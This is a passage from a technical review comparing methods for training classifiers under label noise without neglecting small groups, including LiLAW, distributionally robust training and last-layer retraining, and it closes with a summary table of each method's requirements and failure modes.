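where *σ* is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The first term is largest for easy examples, the second for hard ones and the third for those in between. All examples share the three parameters *α*, *β* and *δ*. After each training batch, the method adjusts them to lower the weighted loss on a batch of validation data, which can contain wrong labels too.

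This adjustment learns less than it seems to, because lowering *α* always shrinks the first term and raising *β* always shrinks the second, whatever the labels are. Apart from the effect of a decay term, the method pushes *α* down and *β* up on every dataset until they reach their set limits. In the paper's illustration, an example whose label the model confidently contradicts starts with 0.85 times the weight of one whose label it confidently agrees with, and ends with 1.8 times. The method shifts weight towards the examples most likely to be mislabelled, though much less strongly than Just Train Twice does.

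The weights also can't distinguish a rare example from a mislabelled one. In the worked example, A's 900 wrong labels and B's 270 correct exceptions have the same *s* and *m*, so they get the same weight throughout.

LiLAW does improve average results under noise. It added 1.35 points on CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong (75.2% without it) and made no difference on clean labels. On Clothing1M, it added 2.2 points. Moturu and colleagues also prove that correct labels have lower loss than wrong ones if, in each class, the right label is more common than any single wrong one and more likely than it is in any other class. But the proof assumes a network that already predicts the best or nearly the best possible probabilities for every case, so it doesn't cover a network that has missed a small group's pattern.

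Their claim about fairness rests on a proposition with four assumptions:

- The disadvantaged group starts with recall no higher than the reference group's, and a false-positive rate no lower.
- Its recall then improves by at least as much as the reference group's.
- Its false-positive rate falls by at least as much.
- It doesn't overtake the reference group on either measure.

Under these assumptions the equalized-odds gap can't grow. But this is true of any training method, since the second and third assumptions are that the lagging group gains more. Whether LiLAW makes this happen is an empirical question.

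The test used the AdultCensus income data without added noise. One of the assumptions fails there because women's false-positive rate started 7 points below men's. The recall gap between men and women narrowed from 5.2 to 2.5 points, but overall recall fell slightly, so men's recall must have dropped. The precision gap between Black and white people widened from 4.7 to 8.1 points. Among 94 Native Americans, recall went from 3 points above white people's to 11 points below, though a change that large can happen by chance in such a small group. Moturu and colleagues warn that the method does not justify autonomous use in high-stakes settings.

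### Focusing on the worst cases while skipping outliers

Another family of methods, distributionally robust training, needs neither group labels nor clusters. It minimises the loss on the examples the model fits worst, say the worst 10%, on the assumption that any neglected group will be among them. Mislabelled examples will be among them too, so an outlier-tolerant version sets aside a small share of examples with the very highest losses and concentrates on the next-worst share.

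This works if the errors have the highest losses. In the earlier case of 10,000 examples, 100 tampered examples have the highest losses and a small group of 100 comes next, so skipping the top 1% and focusing on the next 1% selects exactly the small group. Skipping only 0.5% leaves a focus set that is half tampered, and skipping too much loses the small group, as with trimming. Random label errors, which Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues' theorem does not cover, need not have the highest losses. In the worked example, if the method randomly sets aside 1,000 of the 1,240 disagreements to match the 10% noise rate, the remaining 240 contain about 52 of B's correct exceptions and 188 wrong labels.

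### What each method needs

Most of these methods still use some group labels. RAD, SELF and label spreading use them in the validation data to choose settings, and the experiments on Just Train Twice used them to pick the version of the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images.

Someone who can collect a small set with clean labels and known groups can simply retrain the last layer on equal numbers from each group. Stromberg and colleagues ran this as a baseline, and with clean labels it reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.3% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, better than label spreading with RAD achieved at any noise level above zero. When 30% of the small set was mislabelled, worst-group accuracy fell to 78.1% on Waterbirds and 83.1% on CelebA.

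| Method | What it needs besides the training data | Noise in the tests | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Group labels on validation data | Kept its benefit with 0.5% flipped labels, lost it at 2% | Repeats wrong labels along with the small group |
| GEORGE | A representation in which small groups form clusters | 1% tampered images gave the attacker 16% success | Puts tampered and rare examples in one cluster |
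| Just Train Twice with EPIC's suspects barred | The same as Just Train Twice, and a good stopping point | 1% tampered images | Bars the rare group as well |
| Label spreading, then RAD | A sound representation, and clean validation data with group labels | Up to 30% random errors | Flips the labels of very small clusters |
| Penalty on gaps between clusters | A pretrained model to form the clusters | Up to 50% random errors, and real human errors | Mistakes a noisier group for a neglected one |
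| LiLAW | Validation data, which can be noisy | Up to 90% wrong labels | Gives rare and mislabelled examples the same weight |
| Worst-case training that skips outliers | A good estimate of the share of outliers | Suited to errors that all have the highest losses | Skips the small group, or concentrates on errors |
| Last layer retrained on a balanced set | A small set with clean labels and known groups | Loses accuracy if that set is itself noisy | Can't protect a group that nobody thought to include |
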